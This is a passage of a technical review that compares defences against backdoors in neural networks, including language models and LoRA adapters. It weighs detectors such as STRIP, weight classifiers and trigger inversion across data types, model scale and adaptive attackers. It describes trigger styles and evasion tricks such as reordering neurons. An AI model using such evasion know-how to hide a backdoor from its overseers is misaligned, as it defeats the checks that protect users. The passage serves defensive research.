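Someone protecting a particular system may care less about how widely a defence applies than about whether they can run it. A company that uses a model through a web interface cannot use InverTune, the LoRA detector, Microsoft's scanner or Khilar's method, which all need the model's files. It could use STRIP if the interface returns probabilities, but many interfaces return only an answer.

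Someone who downloads a model has its weights but usually not its training data. Reese and colleagues say this is why TrojAI concentrated on finished models. Abad and colleagues criticise defences that need clean examples from the original training set, and suggest using other examples with similar characteristics instead.

The requirements of a specialised defence may be easier to meet in industry than in a general benchmark. A company with one voice-command system knows which language its customers speak, which microphones they use and what they normally ask for. It can collect recordings, set a cut-off for that system and test the result. It can also use defences that make no sense elsewhere, such as resampling recordings to remove an ultrasonic tone. Resampling should barely reduce accuracy, because speech recognition can work well without such high frequencies, but it would not stop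 a trigger that people can hear. If specialised defences are more reliable in industry, advantages like these could explain why.

Running time is another constraint, and Abad and colleagues found that papers rarely report it. Their own 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each, excluding two defences and any runs that timed out. Some of those runs included training, so they are only a rough guide to how long it takes to inspect a finished model. At the same rate, however, one machine would need about 600 days to inspect 10,000 models. Checking live inputs instead adds time to every request. STRIP with 100 altered copies runs the model at least 100 times per request, which might be acceptable for a small speech model but far too slow for a large language model.

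The harm from a false alarm depends on how the defender responds to it. A voice service that handles a million commands a day would refuse about 30,000 legitimate ones if its live check wrongly flagged 3%. For a site that hosts models, a false alarm might take an hour of an analyst's time. A defender could skip detection and apply a removal method to every model, but then the clean models would lose accuracy for no benefit. Abad and colleagues found that most papers do not discuss how their defence affects a clean model, so a defender often cannot estimate this loss in advance.

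### Screening 10,000 adapters

These drawbacks can make it better to combine defences. Suppose a site hosts 10,000 adapters, 10 of them backdoored. A fast screen flags 95% of the backdoored adapters and 1% of the clean ones. A slower test then examines only the flagged adapters, and flags 90% of the backdoored ones and 5% of the clean ones among them. If the two tests' errors are independent, the expected numbers are as follows.

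| Stage | Backdoored adapters | Clean adapters | Share with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the fast screen | 9.5 | 99.9 | 8.7% |
| Flagged by both | 8.6 | 5.0 | 63% |

The fast screen has a false-alarm rate of only 1%, but more than nine in ten of the roughly 109 adapters it flags are clean. After the slower test, about 13.5 remain flagged, and most of those have a backdoor. If the slower test takes an hour per adapter, testing only the flagged adapters takes less than five days, while testing the whole collection would take about 14 months. On average, the site misses 1.4 of the 10 backdoored adapters.

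The LoRA detector could act as the fast screen, but its published results are not precise enough to support the 1% false-alarm rate assumed in this example. They cannot rule out a rate of 5.8%, at which the detector would flag about 580 clean adapters. About 29 of those would also fail the slower test, and only 23% of the final list would have a backdoor. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need to run the detector on about 300 clean adapters, typical of what people upload, and get no false alarms.

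Microsoft's scanner is a plausible choice for the slower test because it had a detection rate of 88% (36 of 41) on backdoors with fixed outputs. But if most of the attackers used topics as triggers, and the scanner found only 30% of the adapters that reached it, the final list would contain about three of the 10.

The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. A legitimate adapter that always answers in a fixed format might have a concentrated update, which the screen would flag, and low-entropy outputs, which the scanner might flag. If the slower test wrongly flagged half of the clean adapters that reached it, about 50 clean adapters would remain flagged alongside the 8.6 backdoored ones. A defender can reduce this risk by choosing tests that rely on different evidence, and should measure the slower test's false-alarm rate on clean adapters that the screen has already flagged.

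Abad and colleagues recommend combining general defences with ones specific to the data and the system. One way a site could do this is to screen many types of model with the same weight statistics, using a new reference collection for each type, and run specialised tests only on the few models that look suspicious. Reese and colleagues describe weight analysis as fast and trigger inversion as more powerful but computationally demanding, so it makes sense to screen weights first and search for triggers afterwards. They also found that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large, complex models. This would limit the whole system, because a backdoored model that passes the screen never undergoes the slower test. Adapters may be easier to screen, since the detector analyses only the small update and not the billions of weights around it.

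Rejecting an adapter only if it fails both tests also helps an adaptive attacker, who then has to evade only one of them. The site could instead reject any adapter that fails either test. If the tests' errors are independent, this would catch 9.95 of the 10 backdoored adapters on average, but it would also reject about 594 clean ones and require running the slower test on nearly the whole collection. That could be sensible for a hospital that approves a dozen models a year, but it would be hard to justify for a public site that receives thousands of uploads.

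## Measured results across images, text, audio and other tasks

A site that screened every type of model with the same weight statistics would be relying on recipe transfer, because it would have to refit its classifier for each type. Two sets of experiments give some evidence of how well this works. BackdoorMBTI, a benchmark by Yu and colleagues, runs seven defences on images, audio and text, mostly to test how well they remove backdoors or detect triggered inputs. The TrojAI programme ran competitions, called rounds, in which teams had to identify the backdoored models in collections of image, text, reinforcement-learning and malware-detection models.

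### Removing backdoors from image, audio and text models

Yu and colleagues used one dataset and one architecture for each modality. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images, and a smaller convolutional network on SpeechCommands, a dataset of recordings of 35 spoken words. For text, they trained BERT to classify film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. They poisoned 10% of the training data and tried four attacks in each modality.

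The table gives averages over the four attacks, calculated from their results for models trained on ordinary data. Each cell shows the ASR, then clean accuracy, both in per cent.

| Defence | Images | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 / 77.6 | 93.3 / 88.9 | 98.8 / 86.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.5 / 78.7 | 8.4 / 90.4 | 29.3 / 79.1 |
| Fine-pruning | 14.4 / 58.9 | 16.4 / 57.0 | 75.0 / 50.9 |
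| CLP | 20.5 / 49.9 | 93.3 / 88.9 | No result |
| ABL | 0.4 / 41.0 | 72.8 / 37.5 | 44.6 / 46.3 |
| Neural Cleanse | 2.8 / 49.2 | No result | No result |

ABL's audio figures and Neural Cleanse's image figures cover only three attacks.

Fine-tuning is the only method that did well on all three data types. Its ASR on text was much higher than on the other two, at 29.3%, but most of that probably comes from ordinary classification errors rather than the backdoor. Because there are only two classes, any negative review that the model gets wrong counts as a successful attack. For three of the four text attacks, the ASR after fine-tuning averaged 22.4%, while the same models got 20.5% of ordinary reviews wrong. If those errors are spread evenly over the two classes, very little of the backdoor is left in these models.

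The remaining text attack, LWP, had an ASR of 49.8% after fine-tuning, but this seems to be an artefact of the test. Before any defence, the model gave every triggered review the target label and was right for 51.5% of them, so about half of the reviews must already have belonged to the target class. After fine-tuning, it classified 78.3% of the triggered reviews correctly, almost the same as its clean accuracy of 78.0%, so the trigger apparently no longer affected its predictions.

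Fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy on text by seven percentage points. On images and audio, clean accuracy rose slightly, which suggests that those models had not finished training. A ResNet-18 usually exceeds 90% on CIFAR-10, but the ones tested here averaged 77.6%. Fine-tuning may overwrite a backdoor more easily in an undertrained model, so these results could overstate how well it works.

A model can also have a low ASR and still get triggered inputs wrong. The audio attack GIS changes the style of the whole recording. Fine-tuning cut its ASR from 93.6% to 1.6%, but the model then correctly recognised only 16.9% of the altered recordings. A clean model might misclassify many of them too. A voice-command system that misrecognises triggered commands at random is still safer than one that carries out the attacker's chosen command.

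The two pruning methods did much worse. On text, this was because BERT has no batch-normalisation layers for them to prune. On audio, CLP, which had seemed to depend least on the data type, changed neither the attack success rate nor clean accuracy by more than 0.01 points for any attack. Fine-pruning did alter the same network, so the batch-normalisation layers were presumably there, and the most likely explanation is that almost no channel exceeded CLP's cut-off.

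CLP was erratic on images as well, even when the architecture stayed the same. Against SSBA, which uses a different faint trigger for each picture, it reduced the ASR from 99.9% to 2.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Against WaNet, which slightly warps the picture, it cut clean accuracy from 78.0% to 23.1%. When Yu and colleagues trained the WaNet model with a quarter of its labels wrong, CLP left it almost unchanged, with an ASR of 99.5%.

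Abad and colleagues also classify ABL as a parameter-space defence. On images, it almost eliminated the backdoors but reduced the model's clean accuracy by nearly half. On audio, two of the three attacks still had an attack success rate of more than 90% after ABL was applied, and it could not identify any of the poisoned recordings in the ultrasonic attack. Yu and colleagues expect Neural Cleanse to do as well on text and audio once someone adapts it, but they did not test this.

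A single score makes the comparison easier. Reese and colleagues judge removal methods by fidelity, which multiplies the share of the ASR that a defence removes by the share of clean accuracy that it keeps:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

A perfect defence scores 1. Based on the averages in the table, fine-tuning scores 0.95 on images, 0.93 on audio and 0.65 on text. Its text score rises to about 0.92 if we treat the remaining errors as ordinary ones. Fine-pruning scores 0.64 on images, 0.53 on audio and 0.14 on text. CLP scores 0.50 on images and 0 on audio.

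Whether a method edits weights is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will carry over between data types. Fine-tuning, which assumes the least about the network, does carry over. Methods that look for a particular mark of the backdoor in the weights or activations lost far more effectiveness when the data type changed.

Pruning also did relatively poorly in a TrojAI round on removing backdoors from street-sign classifiers, where Reese and colleagues report a fidelity of 0.52 for simple weight pruning. SRI, a research institute that took part in the programme, trained a second network to correct the model's activations as it runs, and scored 0.97 (0.94 in another passage of the same report). SRI's method works in feature space but serves the same purpose as a removal method, which no feature-space method in the earlier evidence did. But it too needs a collection of reference models, and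 SRI trained the correcting network on 288 street-sign models, half of them backdoored.

### Spotting triggered inputs

The benchmark includes two detectors that judge individual inputs, STRIP and activation clustering. Yu and colleagues report their F1 scores, which combine the share of triggered inputs that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. STRIP averaged 38% on images, 16% on audio and 30% on text. F1 scores are hard to interpret when only about one input in ten has a trigger, so the table converts them into detection and false-alarm rates.

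| Detector | Images: triggered / clean inputs flagged | Audio: triggered / clean inputs flagged | Text: triggered / clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 57% / 12% | 48% / 48% | 86% / 40% |
| Activation clustering | 45% / 45% | 32% / 32% | 37% / 38% |

On one image model, STRIP flagged 55.0% of the triggered pictures and judged 89.0% of all pictures correctly. The published scores imply that about 9.5% of the pictures had a trigger, so STRIP must have flagged about 7.5% of the clean ones.

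Activation clustering was no better than guessing in any modality. Yu and colleagues call it consistent across modalities, though at a low level, and describe the results for both it and STRIP as promising. STRIP worked moderately well on images and was useless on audio. On text it caught most triggered reviews but also flagged two in five clean reviews, which would make it unusable as a live filter.

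Earlier tests of the same methods gave very different results. Gao, Kim and colleagues found that STRIP missed less than 6% of triggered speech recordings at a false-alarm rate of 3%, on small convolutional networks similar to the one in this benchmark. Xu, Wang and colleagues measured AUCs of at least 0.80 for activation clustering on voice commands. Since the data type was the same, the implementation or the settings must account for much of the gap. Another result also suggests this. For the ultrasonic attack, STRIP flagged 62% of both triggered and clean recordings, but when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, it flagged 86% of the triggered recordings and only 4% of the clean ones.

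Accuracy is a poor measure of whether label noise helps detection here, because a detector that flagged nothing would score about 90%. Yu and colleagues base their conclusion that it helps on a rise in average detection accuracy from 62.8% to 68.2%. With label noise, activation clustering against a patch trigger flagged fewer pictures, so its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 63.6% even though the share of triggered pictures it caught fell from 45.1% to 33.6%.

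A more basic problem with using the benchmark to compare modalities is that each had its own architecture and most of the attacks differed too, so a poor result on text or audio may not be due to the data type. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only a few models and datasets in each modality. Running the same architecture on pictures and on spectrograms (images of sound) would come much closer to isolating the effect of data type.

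### Detection scores from TrojAI

The TrojAI rounds cover more data types and far more models, but they mostly test whole-model detection. In each round, the organisers gave teams models labelled clean or backdoored to train their detectors on, then tested the detectors on unseen models. Teams refitted or redesigned their detectors for every round, so high scores in several rounds are evidence, at best, that the recipe for building a detector transfers.

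The table collects AUCs from Reese and colleagues. The first column of scores gives results for the weight-statistics pipeline. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the linear classifier, which uses the weights themselves. It subtracts a reference model's weights, selects the most informative differences, and fits a logistic regression to them. The next column gives the best other entry that Reese and colleagues compare with the linear classifier, and the last gives the best score they list under trigger inversion.

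| Round | Weight statistics | Linear weight classifier | Best other entry | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10: object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11: image recognition | – | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 12: malware I | 0.99 | – | – | – |
| 13: object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 14: reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 15: question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | – |
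| 16: reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 17: malware II | 0.99 | – | – | 0.99 |
| 18: malware III | 0.72 | – | – | 0.71 |

Huster and colleagues write that their detector "works remarkably well across many of the existing datasets and domains". The scores mostly support this. The detector scored 0.97 or more on image recognition, question answering and one of the reinforcement-learning rounds, whose data have very little in common. The weight statistics did about as well on malware, reinforcement learning and text, scoring at least 0.95 in five of their seven rounds.

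Data type does not explain the failures either. The linear classifier scored 0.96 in round 10 and 0.52, hardly better than chance, in round 13, though both rounds were object detection. This difference of 0.44 is larger than the difference between any two modalities on which the classifier worked. A likely reason is that a classifier that compares weights has an easier task when the clean models resemble one another. Reese and colleagues explain that round 10 used two architectures and a single dataset, which favours classifiers trained on other models, while round 13 mixed several datasets and architectures.

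The table labels three rounds "malware", but the round names suggest that the models examined PDF files in round 12, Android apps in round 17 and network traffic in round 18. The weight statistics scored 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72. Trigger inversion fell by almost the same amount in round 18, from 0.99 to 0.71, so whatever made the network-traffic models hard was not specific to reading weights. The drop is therefore not good evidence that weight statistics in particular fail to carry over to a new data type.

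AUC also makes round 18 look better than it was. The organisers also scored the detectors' probabilities with cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. The weight statistics scored 0.97, which is worse than always answering 50%. Reese and colleagues say that the pipeline occasionally misjudges a model with high confidence. A defender could still use these scores to rank suspicious models, but should not treat them as reliable probabilities.

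Seven of the nine rounds have a trigger-inversion score and at least one weight-based score. The best weight-based score was higher than the trigger-inversion score in two of these rounds, lower in two and level in three. One of the two leads was only 0.01. The sample is small, and it is selective because the table shows the best methods of each kind and teams did not enter every round. These results don't support the idea that either kind of method carries over better than the other.

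Two of the perfect scores in the last column come from SRI's reinforcement-learning detector, which measures how much the agent's choices and its estimates of future reward shift when each part of a clean observation changes slightly. A backdoored agent responds differently to lava, for instance. The method needs gradients and clean observations, so it belongs with methods that probe a model through its inputs. But it does not reconstruct a trigger, as Reese and colleagues note, so its scores aren't evidence that trigger inversion works in reinforcement learning. Without those two rounds, the weight methods were ahead in two of the remaining five and behind in one.

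The PDF-malware round has no trigger-inversion score. For that round, another team measured which features of a file most influenced the model's output and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.99, the same as the weight statistics. None of the rounds in these tables involves audio, so the evidence that weight analysis can detect backdoors in speech models is still limited to the two models that Fields and colleagues examined.

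### How much of each method stayed the same

Methods with similar scores can require very different amounts of work. Over twelve rounds, a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts used trigger inversion to score 0.90 to 0.92 on image classification, 0.92 to 0.94 on text, 0.93 and 0.96 on object detection, and 1.00 on large language models. Few weight-based methods have been as steady over so many rounds, but the team built a different search for almost every type of model. For image classifiers, it tried the most promising target classes first. For text, it searched over mixtures of words. For object detectors, it restricted the trigger to a polygon and searched over the boxes that the detector draws around objects. For large language models, it searched for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger.

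The team kept rebuilding its searches because older ones performed poorly on new tasks. When it adapted six scanners designed for image classifiers to object detection, their average detection accuracy was 0.61, against 0.94 for the new design. Some took about 50 hours per model in a round with a limit of ten minutes. The team also adapted five existing searches from text classifiers to large language models, including the word-mixture method of Shen and colleagues. Their average AUC was 0.61, against 0.98 for the new method. In both cases the data type stayed the same and only the task changed. The team could reuse an idea such as "find a small change that forces one answer", but it needed a new procedure to apply it.

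Another group, from Indiana University, used trigger inversion and scored between 0.61 and 0.71 on image classification and between 0.75 and 0.95 on text. Taken alone, these results would make trigger inversion look suited to text and weak on images, which is another reason not to read too much into a defence's family.

Weight analysis needed less redesign. The weight-statistics pipeline kept its basic form from malware to language models, which is the best measured support for the claim by Abad and colleagues. For object detection, however, the team extracted many more features, and inspecting the models took 34 hours, compared with less than 50 minutes in any other round. The linear classifier also needed tuning. Reese and colleagues list seven configurations that differ in how they normalise, select and order the weights. On question answering, the AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 depending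 on the configuration, so choosing the wrong one would have lowered the AUC more than most changes of modality did.

Designers sometimes claim this flexibility without testing it. *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (Hossain and Oates, 2022) presents a detector that extracts features from a model's weights and passes them to a classifier. The paper lists being "applicable across domains" among the detector's benefits, but demonstrates it only on image classification and object detection. The detector may well run on a text model, but CLP's audio results show that being able to run on another data type does not guarantee that a defence will work there.

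Input-space defences can also be less accurate when they are more general. Two TrojAI methods, DUBIOUS and DBMAP, vary clean inputs in many ways to record the model's normal range of responses, then reject any new input that produces responses outside that range. Reese and colleagues say that this approach works for any architecture or data type, but that it is more accurate when the defender assumes something about the trigger, such as that it is a photo filter rather than a small shape. Their report gives no figures for the size of this gain.

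Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially in later rounds with larger models. That judgement is about winning rounds, and a team could build a new search for each one. A defender without a research team might care more about how well an existing tool works on a new type of model, and weight methods have the better record on that measure. Reese and colleagues also say that generalisation between domains is limited, and that a technique that works on images often fails on language. This limit applies to both kinds of method, and they repeat it in their chapter on weight analysis.

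### Using a fitted detector without refitting it

All of this evidence concerns refitted methods. Detector transfer is a stricter test, and the TrojAI evaluators tried to run one. To check whether teams had specialised too narrowly, they took detectors from each of three image classification rounds and ran them on the models from the other two. Reese and colleagues explain that the evaluators could not use arbitrary rounds because each detector was tied to its task and modality. Most of these detectors would not run on a different kind of model, so they failed even the weakest standard of carrying over, and nobody could measure how well they transfer between data types.

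Detectors transferred inconsistently even between rounds of the same task. One team's detector from December 2020 did well on models from that round but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. The most successful team's early detectors did well on models from their own round but poorly on the February 2021 models. Its later detectors did better, and by the last of the three rounds some worked well on the August 2020 models and passably on the December ones. The evaluators count this as progress, but it may partly be because the team had by then seen all three kinds of model.

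Detectors can move further when the signal they rely on stays the same:

- SRI's reinforcement-learning detector had an AUC of 0.99 in the environment for which the team built it, and 0.98 in a set of randomised environments without any tuning.
- The Purdue team's detector for large language models scored 1.00 on a revised version of a round at its first attempt, again without tuning.
- A version of the linear classifier reached up to 0.99 on small models trained to recognise pictures of clothing, even when the backdoors it learned from had a different trigger from those in the test.

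Each test applied the detector to new triggers, environments or models within a single modality. The first two results also involve tasks closely related to the original one, so they are weak evidence about whether detectors transfer from images to audio.

*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) reports an input-space detector that breaks an image down into frequencies. Many triggers leave unusual traces in the high frequencies, which represent fine detail. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 lost a good deal of accuracy on German traffic signs. After fine-tuning on 200 examples, its accuracy recovered, and for some attacks it matched or beat a detector trained on traffic signs from the start.

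On a second collection of traffic signs, the detector trained on CIFAR-10 was usually more accurate than the one trained on German traffic signs, even though CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles. Transfer evidently does not depend on similar subject matter. The detector looks for unusual frequencies in images, and a similar one could be refitted to do the same for audio. Text has no obvious equivalent to these frequencies, and without them to measure, the 200 examples that were enough to adapt the detector to new images would be of little use.

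Most weight-based detectors cannot handle models with different numbers of layers, but SRI built one that can. It reduces each layer to 100-bin histograms of its weights and eigenvalues, and ignores the order of the layers. SRI hoped this would help with unfamiliar architectures. In principle, someone could train the detector on image models and then apply it unchanged to speech models.

This flexibility greatly reduced the design's accuracy. In separate submissions to each round, its AUC was 0.98 on reinforcement learning, 0.88 on object detection, 0.77 on text, 0.68 on image recognition and 0.67 on PDF malware. Reese and colleagues suggest that the order of the layers may matter after all and that the histograms may discard too much. When SRI replaced the histograms with the raw weights, the score on PDF malware rose to 0.80, but this version needed too much memory for all but small models.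 In the four rounds that allow a comparison, the histogram version scored between 0.02 and 0.32 below the best weight-based detector, even though it could learn from models of the same kind.

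## Whether parameter-space methods survive a change of model, scale or attacker

Changing the data type usually means changing the model too. Someone who moves from road signs to film reviews, for example, will usually replace a small convolutional network with a much larger transformer that someone else has already trained. A defence that ignores the data can therefore still fail to carry over, because it depends on the model's architecture, its size or the weights from which training started. Attackers also change, and one who knows that defenders inspect weights can try to leave less evidence in them.

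### Starting weights and the order of neurons

Reese and colleagues report that backdoors were significantly easier to detect in models fine-tuned from a single known source, because the detector could subtract the source's weights and examine only the change. For example, if a weight is 0.40 in the public source, 0.41 in a clean fine-tuned copy and 0.47 in a backdoored one, subtraction leaves changes of 0.01 and 0.07, which are easy to tell apart. If the developers had trained each model from scratch, that weight might be anywhere between −1 and 1, and a difference of 0.06 would not help identify the backdoored model.

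Models trained from scratch also differ in the order of their neurons. For example, a network with two hidden neurons might have incoming weights 3 and 1 and outgoing weights 2 and 5, listed in order as (3, 1, 2, 5). Swapping the neurons changes the list to (1, 3, 5, 2) but doesn't change the output for any input. The number of possible orders for a layer of 512 neurons has more than 1,100 digits. A classifier that relies on the 17th weight in a layer therefore uses a different neuron's weight in each model.

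Huster and colleagues deal with this by flattening each layer's weights into a list and sorting it by size, so both versions of the tiny network give the same sorted lists. The table compares their linear classifier with and without sorting, using AUCs from Reese and colleagues. The first four rows cover models trained from random weights for a 2022 detection competition, and the last three cover fine-tuned models from TrojAI's image recognition round.

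| Model and data | Start | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, German traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, street scenes | Fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, street scenes | Fine-tuned | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, street scenes | Fine-tuned | 0.98 | 0.81 |

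Sorting raised the average AUC from 0.67 to 0.94 on the models trained from scratch and lowered it from 0.98 to 0.85 on the fine-tuned ones. The loss makes sense because sorting discards each weight's position, and in fine-tuned models the positions still match across models. Sorting also hides differences in how weights are arranged within a layer. A layer with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has the same sorted list as one with rows (3, 3) and (1, 1), but the first has singular values of 4 and 2 and the second about 4.5 and 0. A classifier that uses singular values can therefore distinguish layers that look identical after sorting.

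Even without sorting, the classifier was perfect on the CIFAR-100 models, so random initialisation does not always make it fail. Reese and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 for both versions on the image recognition round as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with 0.80 and 0.81 for two of its three architectures. The competition results are averages over several trials, each testing about 25 models.

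A defender has to know which version to use, and the attacker can interfere with that choice. An attacker who fine-tunes a public model can reorder its neurons before uploading it, which leaves its accuracy unchanged but spoils the comparison with the source. The defender could then match the neurons to those of the source, much as TSC does between its two curves, or use sorting instead.

Input-space methods are better off here. Reordering a model's neurons does not change its answers, so STRIP gives the same entropy and searching for triggers is no harder. Activation clustering compares inputs within one model, and reordering does not change the distances between their activations. Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch. Feature-space methods that learn from other models, such as SRI's correcting network, are more vulnerable.

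Starting weights also complicate any comparison between data types. The TrojAI organisers trained from scratch where they could, but they fine-tuned public models for the object detection rounds and all the large language model rounds, because training even a small language model from scratch costs too much. Knowing the starting weights may therefore partly explain a good score for weight analysis on text. It cannot explain all of it, since the linear classifier scored only 0.52 on one object detection round, where the starting weights were also public.

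### A different architecture

The last-layer test by Fields and colleagues assumes at least three classes and features that are never negative, so it should have trouble with transformers that sort text into two classes. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the same signature in nine backdoored models that read program code. The two tasks, deciding whether a piece of code has a defect and deciding whether two pieces do the same thing, each had two possible answers. The weights for the attacker's target class did not stand out, even when the pre-trained layers were frozen during training, which should have forced more of the backdoor into the classifier on top.

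The weight-based method did fail to carry over there, but the cause is unclear because the data type, the architecture and the number of classes all differed from those of the image models on which it had worked. Trying the method on transformers that sort code into ten classes would help to separate these possible causes.

CLP has a more basic limitation. Xu and Koffas, in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, point out that its sensitivity measure applies to the channels of convolutional layers, which a transformer's attention mechanism does not have. One can calculate a similar measure for each attention head from its largest singular value, but this new measure needs separate evidence that it works.

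Other families of defence also have architectural limits. Reese and colleagues warn that trigger searches guided by a model's internal features may generalise poorly across architectures, and that searches based on individual neurons are slow on models with many neurons. Unicorn, another trigger-inversion method, did not carry over unchanged even within image data. Abad and colleagues had to modify it to run on the greyscale MNIST digits because it only accepted colour images. STRIP ran on transformers unchanged, but it did little better than chance in the earlier tests on BERT and LLaMA.

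### Larger models

Reese and colleagues found that, with the dataset and trigger fixed, their weight-statistics pipeline became less accurate as models grew. They attribute this to larger models having more weights across which a backdoor can be spread. Suppose a backdoor has to raise one class's score by 10, and each feature the trigger activates has a value of 1. Spread evenly across 20 weights, the backdoor raises each by 0.5, but across 2,000 it raises each by only 0.005. If ordinary weights in the layer vary by about 0.1, a rise of 0.5 is obvious, while a rise of 0.005 cannot be seen in any single weight.

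How well weight analysis works depends on how much of the model's capacity the task requires, not on size alone. Planting a backdoor in a network that needs nearly all its capacity for its normal work disturbs weights that would otherwise look regular, whereas a very large network doing a simple job has many weights that hardly matter. Huster and colleagues reach a similar view and suggest that poisoning may be fundamentally hard to detect from the weights of a model with much more capacity than its task needs. If they are right, a large language model that only sorts reviews into good and bad is close to the worst case for weight analysis.

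Reese and colleagues advise caution about the trend, for two reasons. The classifier needs more reference models when the models are larger, so it may have failed because it had too few examples, even if the backdoor left a clear mark. Architectures also differ in ways other than size, and backdoors may be easier to see in ResNets than in the VGG family of convolutional networks.

The same point affects their judgement that trigger inversion did best in the later rounds, when the models were larger. The organisers also released fewer training models as the programme went on, and for some rounds they released only one clean and one backdoored example. Having fewer training models would hurt a classifier that learns from them, whatever the size of the models it inspects, while a trigger search can work on a single model. The smaller number of examples may therefore explain some of the apparent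 effect of scale.

Trigger searches become slow at larger scales. A method that repeats its search for every class, as Neural Cleanse does, needs ten searches for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet-1K, a standard photograph collection. At one minute per search, that would take ten minutes for CIFAR-10 and almost 17 hours for ImageNet-1K, and each search takes longer on larger pictures. Computing weight statistics takes only one pass through the model file.

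### Larger datasets

Defences can also fail when the architecture stays the same and the dataset becomes harder. Abad and colleagues tested defences from all three families, at their default settings, on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used the same three convolutional networks and one vision transformer for each dataset. Models trained without an attack or a defence averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

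Some defences did very well on MNIST. For example, PDB, which plants its own harmless backdoor to override the attacker's, kept clean accuracy at about 99% with an ASR below 10%. The table gives results on the two harder datasets for the defences that ran on both, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Figures are percentages, averaged over the attacks and architectures for which each defence finished.

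| Defence | Space | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, ImageNet-1K | ASR, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | Parameter | 53.1 | 0.1 | 33.3 |
| CBD | Parameter | 46.4 | 30.5 | 58.9 |
| I-BAU | Parameter | 38.6 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| BadExpert | Parameter | 82.2 | 76.9 | 69.0 |
| NAD | Feature | 61.8 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Trap and Replace | Feature | 53.3 | 14.4 | 11.0 |
| Spectral signatures | Feature | 55.0 | 15.5 | 97.7 |
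| Reback | Input | 36.5 | 0.1 | 57.1 |
| Scale-Up | Input | 61.2 | 19.0 | 87.1 |
| Metasift | Input and parameter | 12.2 | 71.1 | 0.5 |

Every family of defences failed in some cases. On ImageNet-1K, a model that gives every picture the same answer would score 0.1% accuracy. Its ASR would be either 100% or 0%, as with the pruned BERT models. NAD's average ASR of 50.0% therefore probably means that half its runs scored 100%, and Reback's 57.1% that four out of seven did. These figures don't measure whether the backdoor survived.

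I-BAU, NAD and Reback also reduced accuracy to about 1% or less on ImageNet-1K models that had no backdoor. But ABL left clean models at 69.7% and ruined accuracy only when some of the data were poisoned. BadExpert, which tries to recognise triggered inputs, kept accuracy high but failed to detect most of them.

Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data before training begins, was the exception. It was nearly useless on CIFAR-100 but excellent on ImageNet-1K, where its average clean accuracy ranged from 66% to 80% across the four architectures. It is only partly a parameter-space defence, and it can't help someone who has downloaded a trained model.

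Abad and colleagues also measured how far each defence's ASR varied between datasets. If a defence leaves an ASR of 10%, 20% and 60% on three datasets, the mean is 30%, the results differ from it by 20, 10 and 30 points, and the score is the average of those differences, 20 points. A lower score is supposed to be better, but a defence that ruins the model can also score low. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB scored closest to zero, but models treated with the first two lost most or all of their accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and PDB did not finish on that dataset.

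The default settings probably explain much of these failures, as Abad and colleagues acknowledge. When Xu and Koffas ran I-BAU on 200 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy stayed between 70% and 78%, compared with 1.7% here. The architecture and number of classes were different, but I-BAU can evidently be applied to a model that recognises full-size photographs without ruining its accuracy. Chance also affects the results, since the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences when Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times.

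Backdoor removal can become less effective even when clean accuracy holds up. Xu and Koffas tested three parameter-space methods against the same eight attacks on three image datasets. One of the methods, FT-SAM, is a form of fine-tuning that shrinks neurons with unusually large weights. The averages below are calculated from their results.

| Defence | ASR, CIFAR-10 | ASR, German traffic signs | ASR, 200 ImageNet classes |
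|---|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 11.0% | 32.9% |
| I-BAU | 22.5% | 23.4% | 32.8% |
| CLP | 19.9% | 27.4% | 69.4% |

CLP's decline across image datasets most weakens the argument that parameter-space methods carry over, because CLP assumes the least about the data. Against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the picture, CLP left an ASR of 2.1% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. The models were ResNets for the first two datasets and a newer convolutional network for the third, so part of the decline may come from the architecture. FT-SAM also needed adjusting, although the data were still images. Its usual training schedule reduced clean accuracy on the ImageNet models to 46.5%, so Xu and Koffas shortened it.

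### Language models that generate text

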